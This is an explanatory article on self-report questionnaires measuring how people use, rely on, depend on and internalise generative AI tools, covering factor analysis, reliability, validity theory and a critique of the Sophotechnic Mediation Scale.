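# Measuring how people internalise AI tools: self-report scales and their validity problems

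## What are self-report scales of AI use, and how are they judged?

A self-report scale of AI use is a questionnaire in which people describe their own use of artificial intelligence, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with short statements called items. Researchers combine the answers into one or a few scores. Most recent scales concern generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. For example, *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) includes the item "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources", which students rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Psychologists call the attribute they hope to measure a construct, which in this example is a habit of checking.

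Researchers are the main users, and they relate the scores to other information about the same people. For example, *Career-related psychological cognitions and career exploration behavior among Chinese college students* links 1,445 undergraduates' reported use of generative AI to how actively they explored careers. The scales are also intended for employers and trainers. WorkAI's *New Validated Measure Supports Research on AI Readiness at Work*, from a Finnish research project, recommends a five-item scale of workers' confidence in learning AI for organisational studies, for training evaluations, and for finding groups that may need extra help. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed such measures with workplace training in mind and found no evidence that would justify a workplace cutoff, such as a score below which an employer sends everyone on a course.

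### The families of scales

The scales differ in what people report. Use and engagement scales record how often people use AI and how they use it. Attitude scales record whether people welcome AI; the four-item AGAWA scale, from *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), covers attitudes towards generative AI as a possible colleague. Self-efficacy scales record how confident people are that they can learn or use AI tools. Literacy scales record how people judge their own knowledge and skill, often under headings such as awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. Trust scales record how trustworthy people find an AI system, whether or not their judgement is sound.

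Dependence scales measure use that people cannot easily give up, so *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) includes a question on whether respondents have tried to cut down and failed. Critical thinking scales measure what people do after an AI tool gives them an answer. The 13 items in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) cover verification, the motivation to understand, and reflection. Internalisation scales are the most ambitious, because they are meant to measure whether using a tool has lastingly changed how a person thinks or acts. One example is the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale, which 3,932 Brazilian workers answered.

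The types of scale overlap. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, counted self-efficacy scales as literacy scales because he found the distinction heavily blurred in practice. Verí separates self-efficacy, trust, reliance and dependence from competence, arguing that beliefs about a tool are not direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly. Verí's division seems safer, since confidence can differ from tested skill.

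Lintner's review also gives the best picture of the field as it stood two years ago. He searched up to June 2024 and found 22 studies of 16 AI literacy scales, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen of the scales relied on self-report, and three were tests with right and wrong answers. He graded them against COSMIN, a set of standards from health measurement. The scales did well on the two properties that researchers can compute from a single round of answers, which are whether the items group as intended and whether people answer related items consistently. Few studies had checked the content with the intended respondents, repeated the measurement, or tested whether scores respond to change, and none had estimated measurement error. Trainers need these checks to know whether a course worked, but researchers probably neglect them largely because they require interviews or a second round of data.

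Verí searched for newer instruments up to August 2026, but the search was targeted and may have missed some. Several of the new instruments are tests, including GLAT, which has 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI, and AICOS-S, which has 12 questions and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. Others are self-report scales of critical thinking, reliance, dependence and the handling of AI-generated information. Verí found no validated scale for individuals that covers the full job of supervising AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks for a person. That job includes granting narrow permissions, noticing when a plan no longer fits, and checking an agent's report that it has finished. Many of the questionnaires are still written for people who type a question and read an answer.

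### From definition to pilot

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social research, divides the work into three phases: generating items and checking their content, constructing the scale, and evaluating it. In *Development and Validation of the Generative AI Engagement Scale*, for example, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) wanted to capture both the frequency and the quality of use. They divided engagement into Use Frequency, which covers how often people use generative AI for their own interests and for tasks, and Interaction Style, which covers how they use it and consists of Questioningness, Expressiveness and Preciseness. With this definition, the scale can separate frequent users from rare ones and precise users from vague ones, but a high score doesn't show whether the person could do without the tool.

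Researchers next write the items. *Scale development*, a review of common failings, distinguishes deductive writing, which derives items from the literature and existing scales, from inductive writing, which starts from what members of the target population tell researchers. The Engagement Scale draws on the literature, and *Research on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Behavior* traces its two parts to existing frameworks of motivation and interaction in human–computer research. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* used the inductive method. Interviewers asked people which psychological and behavioural signs mark someone as overly dependent on generative AI, then turned the transcripts into items. This brings in experience that a literature search would miss, but it assumes that over-dependence exists and that laypeople can recognise it, so some of the items may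 reflect popular ideas about dependence.

Experts then judge whether the items fit the definition. For the AGAWA scale, nine people saw the four intended items mixed with four others about generative AI, such as one on whether it will let almost anyone become an artist, and marked whether each was relevant to the construct. The researchers required 70% agreement, and all four intended items passed, with 78%, 78%, 89% and 100%. With nine judges, 78% is seven votes and 67% is six, so either of the two lowest-scoring items would have failed if it had lost one vote. COSMIN, as Lintner applies it, also requires members of the target population to take part.

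Respondents may understand an item in a way no expert foresaw. To check for this, researchers try the questionnaire on a small group in a pilot and ask people in cognitive interviews how they arrived at each answer. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, describe interviews about an item on the importance of family. Dutch respondents had their household in mind, while Spanish respondents also thought of more distant relatives, so the two countries' scores were not comparable. Workers may also interpret "use generative AI" differently. One may count the summary at the top of a search page, while another counts only long sessions with a chatbot. Early data also show which items fail to distinguish between people. Lintner found that for nearly half the items in SNAIL, a 31-item AI literacy scale, more than 15% of respondents gave the lowest possible answer.

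### Factors, loadings and fit

Zhang and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 414 people and used factor analysis to see which answers rise and fall together. The method explains the correlations among items by a small number of unobserved variables, the factors. For an item that depends on one factor, the model is

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a person's answer to item *i*, *F* is the person's position on the factor, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is whatever is peculiar to that item, including chance. The number λ<sub>i</sub> is the loading. When researchers put all the variables on a standard scale, the loading equals the correlation between item and factor, and the model predicts that two items correlate at the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate at .56. A loading of .3 means that the factor accounts for only 9% of the differences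 in answers to that item, and researchers commonly drop such items.

Exploratory factor analysis uses the data to estimate how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes that structure in advance and checks how well it reproduces the observed correlations. Zhang and colleagues ran both. The exploratory analysis should come first, and the confirmatory analysis should use different responses, because a structure will naturally fit the responses it was derived from. Hou and colleagues took this care with their reliance scale, which Verí reviews. They ran the exploratory analysis on 800 responses, then the confirmatory analysis on 730 that they had held back and on 1,173 from a second problem-solving activity.

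Three indices usually summarise the fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model against a baseline in which no item correlates with any other. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those that the model predicts. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the number of ways in which the model could have failed:

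$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\ 0)}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

Here χ² measures the total misfit and *N* is the number of people. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the researcher estimated from them. For a correct model, χ² averages about *df*, which puts RMSEA near zero. With 401 people and 50 degrees of freedom, a χ² of 100 gives an RMSEA of .05 and a χ² of 178 gives .08. By convention, a good model has a CFI of at least .95, an SRMR of at most .08 and an RMSEA of at most .06. Many researchers also accept a CFI of .90 or an RMSEA of .08.

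| | CFI | SRMR | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cutoff for good fit | ≥ .95 | ≤ .08 | ≤ .06 |
| PUGenAI-31 (problematic use) | .968 | .027 | .080 |
| PUGenAIS-9 (short version) | .948 | .038 | .045 |
| AICOS-S (test of AI knowledge) | .995 | .036 | .014 |

*Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* describes the overall fit of the PUGenAI-31 as excellent, which is generous because its RMSEA is at the edge of what most researchers accept. The short version has a better RMSEA but a worse CFI. The indices measure different aspects of fit, so readers should be able to see all of them.

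Competing models can also fit the same data well. Sireci and Benítez report a study of computational thinking that tested three models and found adequate fit for all of them. The loadings pointed to a single dimension, algorithmic thinking, although the theory predicted several. Good fit doesn't establish what a factor measures either. Items may correlate because they measure the same attribute, because they are worded similarly, or because some respondents agree with most statements.

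### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a score, or more exactly the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. The figure that researchers report most often is Cronbach's alpha, which they compute from one round of answers. In its standardised form it depends on only two quantities, the number of items *k* and their mean correlation *r̄*:

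$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least .70. With a mean correlation (*r̄*) of .30 between items, five items give an alpha of .68, ten give .81 and twenty give .90, so a researcher can raise alpha just by adding items of the same quality. Repeating one question in slightly different words also raises alpha, because it increases *r̄*.

The dimensions of the Engagement Scale have alphas between .74 and .84. The final version has 20 items, eight on frequency and twelve on interaction. If these divide evenly over the five dimensions, four to each, the alphas imply mean inter-item correlations of roughly .42 to .57. AICOS-S has a similar alpha, .71, but by the same arithmetic its twelve items have a mean correlation of only about .17. A low correlation is acceptable in a knowledge test, which should cover different facts, but scales with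 similar alphas can differ greatly in how strongly their items correlate.

A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale measures one thing. Suppose ten items form two clusters of five, with correlations of .60 within each cluster and zero between them. The mean correlation is .27 and alpha is .78. A researcher who looked only at alpha would consider the scale acceptable and combine two unrelated attributes into one score.

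Researchers check whether a scale gives consistent scores over time by having the same people take it again. Verí reports that the Generative AI Dependency Scale, which its developers tested in six studies with 1,333 participants, had a retest coefficient of .87, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same score. WorkAI's confidence scale was also stable across two measurements of working people. These figures are good by the standards of the field, but the scales are less useful for tracking one person. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), and a change has to exceed 1.96 × √2 standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At a reliability of .87, that threshold is one standard deviation, which is a large change to expect from a training course. Group averages are far more precise because individual errors tend to cancel out,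 provided the errors are random and the course has not simply taught people which answers sound good.

### What makes a score valid

Validity concerns whether a score means what its label says, and even a perfectly consistent score can mean something else. The modern discussion begins with *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which followed an attempt by a committee of the American Psychological Association to settle what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests have an obvious criterion to check them against, as when an entrance exam should predict later grades, but Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes that have none. AI literacy is one such attribute. Lintner left criterion validity out of his assessment of AI literacy scales because in January 2024 there was no gold standard to compare them with.

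They proposed testing the theory around the construct. A researcher states how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to behaviour, then checks whether the scores fit those expectations. They called this web of expectations a nomological network. Scores should correlate more strongly with measures of similar things than with measures of different things. Sireci and Benítez give an example from adult education, where 178 students took two exams. Reading scores on the two exams correlated .73 and mathematics scores correlated .67, while correlations between reading and mathematics were between .45 and .50.

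Zhang and colleagues checked the Engagement Scale in this way. They found that predictors from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, a standard model of why people adopt software, explained use for personal interest differently from use for tasks. This is modest support for keeping the two apart, because such predictors normally come from questionnaires as well, and people who answer one questionnaire favourably tend to answer the next one favourably too. The same doubt applies to some of the correlations in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, where people who reported more critical thinking also scored higher on openness, extraversion and positive mood. Its last study added a fact-checking task with a chatbot, and that evidence is harder to explain by favourable answering. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*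 that few researchers test their networks quantitatively, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

By the 1990s the psychologist Samuel Messick had combined the separate types of validity into one overall judgement, which covers the content of a test, the statistical structure of the answers and the consequences of using the scores. The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), take a similar approach. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The evidence can come from the content of the items, how people arrive at their answers, the test's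 internal structure, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The publishers are revising the *Standards*. They appointed a committee in 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and AERA and NCME invited comments on the proposed changes at a joint session in 2026.

On this account, nobody can validate a scale once and for all. In the study of Chinese undergraduates, for example, the researchers reworded 10 of the Engagement Scale's 20 items for career preparation and gave them in Chinese, without back-translation, expert review or cognitive interviews. After collecting the data, they kept five items. They describe the result as an adaptation for one study, not a validated short form. The evidence that Zhang and colleagues gathered does not carry over to those five items, even though the methods section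 names the original scale.

Denny Borsboom and his co-authors think this tradition misunderstands what validity is. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed that for a test to be valid, the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, the same three argued that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. On this view, correlations with other variables can be evidence of validity, but they are not what makes a test valid. Suppose employees agree that work would be hard without AI because their employer sets deadlines that assume they use it. Their answers might correlate well with hours of use and with worry about outages, but the scale would be measuring the demands of the job.

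Sireci and Benítez agree that a test should measure what its makers intend, but argue that this is not enough, because decisions based on the scores affect people and need to be justified. Critics of the *Standards* reply that the official definition of validity conflates what a score means with whether someone should use it. Both sides have a point, and they can judge the same scale differently. A literacy score may combine several things that people learn separately, such as facts about language models and rules about privacy. Probably no single attribute drives all the answers, so on Borsboom's view the total measures nothing. A trainer could still find it useful for planning a course, and under the *Standards* could defend that use with evidence.

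The stricter view is hard to avoid for internalisation, because the claim is about something that exists in the person. A confirmatory factor model assumes that the factor causes the answers, so good fit does not rule out heavy use, enthusiasm or a habit of agreeing as the cause. Under the *Standards*, a researcher could make the more modest claim that these workers describe AI as part of how they think. On Borsboom's view, a scale of internalisation is valid only if the lasting change has taken place and causes the answers.

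## What does it mean to internalise an AI tool?

Someone who has internalised a tool has changed in a way that lasts after they stop using it. A worker who drafts reports with a chatbot for a year may learn to organise an argument better on her own, or she may write better reports only while the chatbot is open. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, distinguished these outcomes. He called improvement while working with a computer an effect *with* the technology, and the durable, general "cognitive residues" that the work leaves behind an effect *of* it. Salomon (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, argued that technology enriches thinking most when people engage with it consciously, so he did not expect all computer users to benefit equally.

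To say that someone has internalised an AI tool is to make a claim about effects *of* AI, meaning changes in the person that last when they aren't using the tool. Theorists disagree about whether to expect such effects, and some doubt that it matters whether a change is inside or outside the head.

### From outside aid to inner function

The oldest of these theories comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s. He held that many mental abilities begin as something people do with outside help, from another person or from signs such as words and tally marks. For example, a child who learns to add on her fingers later follows the same procedure in her head. Salomon names this as one of two ways computers could leave a residue. The other is "skill stretching", in which the computer makes unfamiliar demands on a skill the person already has.

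Vygotsky's account suggests that a worker who often asks a chatbot for objections to her plans might start to raise those objections herself. But she would have to take over the process of finding objections, and she may learn little about how to do that from a finished answer.

Cognitive Mediation Networks Theory, which underlies the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale, extends this idea to technology in general. Campello de Souza, Serrano de Andrade Neto and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AIs in Higher Education*, explain that when a task would overload people, they use structures in their surroundings, called external mechanisms, as extra computing power. With repeated use, people learn the regularities in how an external mechanism works and build a matching internal mechanism. The researchers compare this internal mechanism to a device driver, the software that lets a computer operate a device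 such as a printer. Similar external mechanisms can share an internal one, so someone who has learned one search engine can soon use another.

The theory associates each major technology with its own way of thinking. "Hyperculture" is the way of thinking associated with the computers and internet of roughly 1990 to 2010. Hypercultural people are comfortable with digital technology and draw analogies from it, look information up instead of memorising it, and switch quickly between tasks. Campello de Souza and colleagues also credit hyperculture with better results in IQ tests, general knowledge and academic work.

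"Sophotechnia" is the counterpart for generative AI. Its external mechanisms are AI systems and the communities and markets around them. Its internal mechanisms include knowing how to instruct a system, roughly how it processes information, which sources it can draw on, where it is biased, and how those communities work. Campello de Souza (2025), in *Psychometric Validation of the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale*, defines the result as an internalised way of thinking and acting that develops through prolonged engagement, and stresses that it is more than frequent use.

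A device driver stays installed when someone unplugs the printer, but it cannot print. Likewise, nearly everything on the list of sophotechnic internal mechanisms is knowledge about AI, and a person could keep all of it without becoming any better at writing, planning or analysis. The theory therefore makes two separate claims. The first is that people learn to operate AI and can apply this knowledge to similar systems, which researchers could test by giving them an unfamiliar system. The second, more ambitious claim is that people come to think differently in general, as the IQ results are supposed to show for hyperculture, and researchers would have to take the AI away to test it.

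The theory's predictions about age have found little support. According to the 2024 paper, the younger people are when they start, the more sophisticated their internal mechanisms tend to be. Yet its 41 professors scored slightly higher on hyperculture than its 91 students (.68 against .64), although the professors had first used information technology at an average age of 35 and the students at 15. The professors had also used it for longer, which may explain the difference. In the later samples of Brazilian workers, people who started using generative AI after the age of 25 had higher sophotechnia scores than younger starters once both had used it for about a year. Campello de Souza attributes this to the older starters' professional experience and considers the theory strengthened. But if the theory is compatible with an advantage for either group, the age pattern is little evidence for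 it.

### Tools as parts of the mind

Other theorists deny that anything needs to move inward. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their imagination, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. They often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers conclude that this on-screen rotation is part of the player's thinking, because it would count as thinking if it happened in the head.

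They then extend the argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this the more contentious half of their case. It is easier to accept that a calculator someone always carries is part of how she calculates than that a notebook can contain a belief.

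Four features of Otto's notebook support the argument. He rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, automatically accepts what he finds, and consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they expected the internet to lack several of these features, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

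Many workers now have a chatbot within reach all day, so the condition of constant and easy access is largely met. Automatic acceptance is a harder condition to apply, because a worker who checks every answer does not meet it, yet she would score high on critical thinking scales for checking. A chatbot also writes text that its user has never seen before and so cannot have already endorsed. It therefore seems a better candidate for extended thinking than for extended belief.

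On this account, taking the tool away lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of their brain would. Clark and Chalmers also think brains adapt to aids that are reliably present, as they have to language. But their argument doesn't depend on this adaptation, and they don't predict whether people who lose a tool will do better or worse than they did before they had it.

In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) applied a similar idea to learning. In his example, a student has made careful, well-organised notes on medieval history. Most psychologists would say that she has learned only what is in her head. Perkins proposed counting the student and her notebook as one system, which has also learned what is in the notes. In his view, it doesn't matter which part holds the knowledge, only how easily the system can find and use it. He conceded that even a well-indexed notebook is not equivalent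 to thoroughly memorised facts.

Perkins also warned against assuming that people use a tool well just because they have it. Students with word processors mostly corrected spelling, grammar and minor points of style, while experienced writers used word processors to restructure whole drafts. Researchers therefore have to measure skill with a tool separately from access to it.

Perkins complained that schools keep trying to turn the "person-plus" back into a "person-solo" for examinations, though people rarely have to work that way outside school. An employer could object in the same way to testing staff without AI, since they will have it at work. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to predict their output, but weaker if it is meant to show whether AI has changed the staff themselves, because they could do good work with AI without having changed at all.

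### Doing less of the work

The most modest account of internalising an AI tool is cognitive offloading, which the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed in 2016. People reduce their mental work by using something outside the head for memory, calculation or control. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report reads less of it and will probably remember less, but she may still be able to summarise the next one herself as well as before.

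Offloading alone therefore doesn't imply a lasting gain or loss. A researcher who predicts a loss must also assume that skills decay when people stop practising them, and one who predicts a gain must assume that people put the effort they save into something that teaches them more. Both assumptions are plausible for some tasks, but each needs its own evidence.

Evidence from older technologies gives only limited support to the fear of lasting cognitive loss. An article from the Rotman School of Management argues that studies often cited as evidence of long-term harm to memory or attention have shown temporary effects. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers more than 500 empirical studies and finds that research on earlier technologies mostly describes disruptions to how people allocate their mental resources, which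 is closer to a change in how people work than to a lost ability. The review set out to collect risks and negative associations, so it cannot show how they compare with any benefits. It also reports early signs that the risks of generative AI may differ in kind, which is a reason not to extrapolate from search engines to chatbots.

### AI as part of the self

Self-expansion theory, which concerns how people see themselves, began as a theory of close relationships. According to the theory, people want to be capable of more and partly achieve this by treating a partner's resources and perspectives as their own. Researchers have long measured how far people do this by asking them to choose from pairs of circles that range from separate to almost completely overlapping. In *Beyond Overlap*, He, Lee and Yao (2026) adapted this method for the Inclusion of AI in Self scale.

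The scale has four pictorial items adapted from a measure of people's connection with nature, with "AI" replacing "nature". Respondents choose how far the circles for "me" and "AI" overlap, how far apart they are, how close AI is to the centre of the self, and how large its circle is. The instructions are to give the first answer that comes to mind. Ten people explained their choices in interviews, and two coders found that the interviewees had mostly read the pictures as intended.

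He and colleagues tested the scale in China on 195 students, then on 513 employees, and finally on 240 people from both groups. All had used AI before. The four items formed a single factor, with alphas of .82, .82 and .75. Scores were stable over two weeks, with retest coefficients of .88 for students and .90 for employees, although only 30 people from each group were retested. In the third study, people who included AI more in the self worried less about AI threatening their jobs 15 days later (r = −.36). The researchers had not measured this worry at the start, so they cannot tell whether it had changed.

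A more serious problem is the overlap with AI identity, an existing construct for how far people regard their use of AI as part of who they are. He and colleagues consider identity a consequence of including AI in the self. Among employees, the two factors correlated at .81, so they shared about 66% of their variance. The inclusion factor explained only 56% of the variance in its own four items. The scale therefore failed this test of discriminant validity, which requires a factor to explain more variance in its own items than it shares with the other factor. Among students it passed narrowly, with 52% explained and 50% shared.

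Two other tests supported the scale. One compared correlations between the items of the two scales with correlations within each scale, and the result for employees was .65, well below the usual limit of .85. The other ruled out a perfect correlation between the factors, but this is weak evidence, because two measures of nearly the same thing would also pass with enough respondents. Inclusion and identity may be distinct, but if a researcher found that one of them predicted something among employees, the other might have predicted it just as well.

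He and colleagues also separate inclusion from dependence, because people can rely on AI out of habit without feeling that it is part of them. But their account of the size item weakens this distinction, since they write that the larger the share of the self AI occupies, the more people outsource to it and the harder they find it to function without it. Among students, inclusion scores correlated .45 with a scale of dependence on chatbots. Someone who lost access to AI might feel that she had lost a part of herself and still do her job well. Self-expansion theory may well predict how people would feel in that situation, but it makes no clear prediction about how well they would work.

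### What happens when the tool is gone

The theories differ most clearly in what they imply about a person who no longer has the tool. Suppose researchers measure an analyst's work on the same kind of task three times. *U*<sub>0</sub> is her score without AI before she ever used it. After a year of use, *A*<sub>1</sub> is her score with AI and *U*<sub>1</sub> is her score without it. Salomon's two effects are then

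$$\text{effect with} = A_1 - U_1 \qquad\qquad \text{effect of} = U_1 - U_0$$

Suppose a person scored 60 before using AI and now scores 80 with it. If she then scores 70 without it, she has kept a gain of 10 points, as internalisation predicts. If she is back at 60, she has offloaded work without any lasting effect. If she scores 50, she is worse off than before, which is a sign of dependence. Vygotsky and Campello de Souza both use "internalisation" to mean that people acquire something, although the term could in principle cover any lasting change, including a lost skill.

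Her work gets worse in all three cases, by 10, 20 or 30 points. An employer who sees work get worse during an outage therefore can't conclude that staff depend on AI, because even someone who had learned a great deal from it would do worse without it. To tell the cases apart, the employer needs to know how well people worked before they had AI.

Researchers also need a comparison group, because analysts learn from a year on the job even without AI. If similar colleagues without AI improved from 60 to 70, an analyst who scores 70 has gained nothing from AI, and one who is still at 60 has missed out on 10 points of learning. An analyst may also score low on her first day without the tool because she is out of practice, so researchers should test her again after she has had time to readjust.

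People can estimate these differences in a questionnaire, but few know what they would score without AI, let alone what they would have scored if they had never used it. Easy access to outside information may also lead people to misjudge how much they know without it. Most scales instead measure present habits and feelings, which fit several of the theories equally well.

### When names mislead

The Sophotechnic Mediation Scale includes a question on how often people rely on AI tools to make informed decisions or solve complex problems. For "rely on", the Portuguese original uses *conta com* ("count on"). Answers run from 0 for "never" to 4 for "all the time", and a higher answer raises the internalisation score. None of the scored questions covers what people can do without AI.

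A scale of dependence contains a very similar idea. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave 576 students 15 items on dependence. One item describes AI as "an indispensable part of my knowledge system or external brain", and agreeing with it raises the dependence score. It belongs to a factor that the researchers named "Cognitive Integration and Habit", a name that would also suit a scale of internalisation.

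An accountant who works through every difficult case with a chatbot would probably score high on both items. On one scale her habit counts as a sign that she has developed a new mode of thinking, and on the other as a sign that she cannot do without the tool. Clark and Chalmers might say that the chatbot has become part of how she thinks. Her answers don't help to decide between these three descriptions, because all of them fit the same behaviour.

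Readers can make a mistake here that psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that measures with the same name capture the same thing. Zhu and colleagues use "integration" for a component of dependence, He and colleagues use it to mean that AI has entered a person's self-concept, and Campello de Souza uses it for working AI into complex tasks. A reader who combined their findings on "AI integration" would mix a possible problem, a self-image and a working method.

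The jangle fallacy is to assume that measures with different names must capture different things. Internalisation and dependence sound like opposites, so an employer might give staff both scales, hoping to encourage one and discourage the other. If both scores largely reflect heavy use, they will rise and fall together and the employer will learn little from the second. Two similar items don't prove this, since each scale has many others. Researchers could test it by giving both scales to the same people and checking whether the scores still differ after accounting for amount of use. The same risk applies to inclusion and AI identity, which had a correlation of .81 among employees.

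Researchers can avoid both fallacies by linking each term to an observation that would distinguish it from similar terms. The table gives one for each of the six terms that people most often confuse when discussing AI at work.

| Term | Meaning | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Working with an AI tool for any purpose | Logs record how often a person opens the tool and for which tasks, whatever the results |
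| Reliance | Acting on the tool's output or handing it part of a task | The person adopts the tool's answer; the reliance is excessive if she also adopts errors that researchers have planted |
| Trust | Believing that the tool is trustworthy | The person expects an answer to be right before she has checked it, even if she then checks it or decides not to use it |
| Skill | Getting good results with AI | The person does better than others who have the same tool and the same task, and still does so with an unfamiliar AI system |
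| Dependence | Use that a person cannot easily give up, or that leaves her worse off without the tool | The person tries to cut down and fails, or her unaided work falls below its level before she used AI and stays there |
| Internalisation | A lasting change in how a person thinks or acts, beyond the use itself | Weeks after losing the tool, the person's unaided work has improved more since she first used AI than that of similar people who never used it |

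## What does a scale of AI internalisation ask, and do its items form one measure?

Campello de Souza uses the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale to measure how far people have internalised generative AI. To evaluate the scale, he analysed answers from 3,932 workers in and around Recife, a city in north-eastern Brazil. Business students at a federal university collected the answers between 2023 and 2025 as part of a course. They approached people in public places and interviewed them one at a time, out of earshot of passers-by. The students were told to balance the sample by sex, age, education and employment sector.

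Each worker answered once. Their mean age was 37, about 57% had a university degree and 41% worked in the public sector. Campello de Souza writes that the students approached people at random, but nobody drew names from a list of Recife's workers, so the sample can't show how common any level of internalisation is in the city. The sampling method matters less for testing whether the questions belong together, because that depends on how the answers relate to each other.

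His exclusions matter more for that purpose. Before the analysis, he removed questionnaires with missing data, inconsistent patterns or clearly implausible answers. Many survey researchers do something similar, but he doesn't report how many questionnaires he removed or what counted as inconsistent. If he dropped people whose answers to different questions seemed inconsistent with each other, he will have raised the correlations that his reliability and factor results depend on.

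### What the questions cover

The questionnaire has 17 questions, 13 of which count towards a score between 0 and 1. The other four cover whether the person has ever used an AI tool, how many months they have used AI regularly, what their employer is doing with AI, and what effects they expect from it. The table sorts the scored questions by subject. The loadings, which show how strongly each question relates to the common factor, come from an exploratory analysis of all the workers.

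| Subject | Scored questions | Loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and tasks tried | Which of 15 kinds of AI tool the person has used, in a free or paid version; which of 12 tasks they have done with AI | .73, .82 |
| Frequency | How often they count on AI for decisions or complex problems; use browser extensions for ChatGPT; explore a topic in conversation with AI | .79, .64, .81 |
| Confidence | How sure they are that they can word a request to get the result they want; tell AI-generated content from the results of internet research | .75, .76 |
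| Self-rated knowledge | How well they know AI's limitations and biases; the difference between AI output and internet searches; ethical guidelines for using AI | .70, .75, .77 |
| Community and news | How much experience they have of groups and forums about AI; how often they follow news about AI | .67, .73 |
| Felt effect on thinking | How far AI has affected their ideas about knowledge, learning and problem-solving | .73 |

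Several of these questions fit poorly with the definition of internalisation as something that develops through prolonged engagement. The list of tools includes everything a person has ever used, so someone who tried ten chatbots for an afternoon each would outscore, on that question, someone who has used one chatbot every day for two years. A paid version also scores two points and a free version one, so a worker's score can rise because her employer bought a licence.

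The questions on knowledge, news and forums have a different weakness: people who make little use of AI can score well on them. A journalist who covers AI ethics but refuses to write with a chatbot would probably know AI's biases, follow the news closely and read the forums.

Only the question on felt effects comes close to asking about a change in cognition. Workers rate, from "not at all" to "profoundly", how far AI has affected "the way you think about" what knowledge is, how people learn or how to solve problems. Taken literally, the question concerns their ideas about these subjects. A teacher who has concluded that take-home essays are now pointless could truthfully answer "profoundly", even if she plans her lessons as before. The question also doesn't ask whether the effect is good or bad, so a worker who feels sharper and one who fears that she has become lazy can both give the top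 answer. Nor does it ask whether the effect would last if they stopped using AI.

The question on felt effects is the only one of the 13 that directly concerns a change in thinking, but it has very little influence on the total score. Its loading is typical, so its correlations with the other questions may be typical too, at about .55. If they are, a score based on the other 12 questions would correlate at about .998 with the full score, and workers would rank in almost the same order. The same is true of leaving out any other single question.

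### Reliability and fit

The scale's internal consistency is high. The mean correlation between questions in the whole sample is .554, which gives a standardised alpha of

$$\alpha = \frac{13 \times .554}{1 + 12 \times .554} = \frac{7.202}{7.648} = .94$$

Alpha was between .93 and .95 in each year. It is this high partly because the scale has 13 questions. With that many, a mean correlation between questions of only .41 would give an alpha of .90. Nobody answered twice, so the study can't show whether scores are stable over time, which matters for a supposedly lasting attribute.

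In the exploratory factor analysis, one factor accounts for 56% of the variance in the answers, while a second would account for less than 4%. The results were similar in each year. Campello de Souza concludes that the questions measure a single dimension rather than a set of separate skills.

His confirmatory analysis gives weaker support. A one-factor model of 13 questions has 65 degrees of freedom, because there are 91 observed variances and covariances and the researcher estimates 26 quantities from them, a loading and a unique variance for each question. The misfit, χ², was 2,558.79, so

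$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{2558.79 - 65}{65 \times 3931}} = .099$$

This is above even the lenient limit of .08. The CFI of .924 meets only the lenient standard of .90, while the SRMR of .045 is good.

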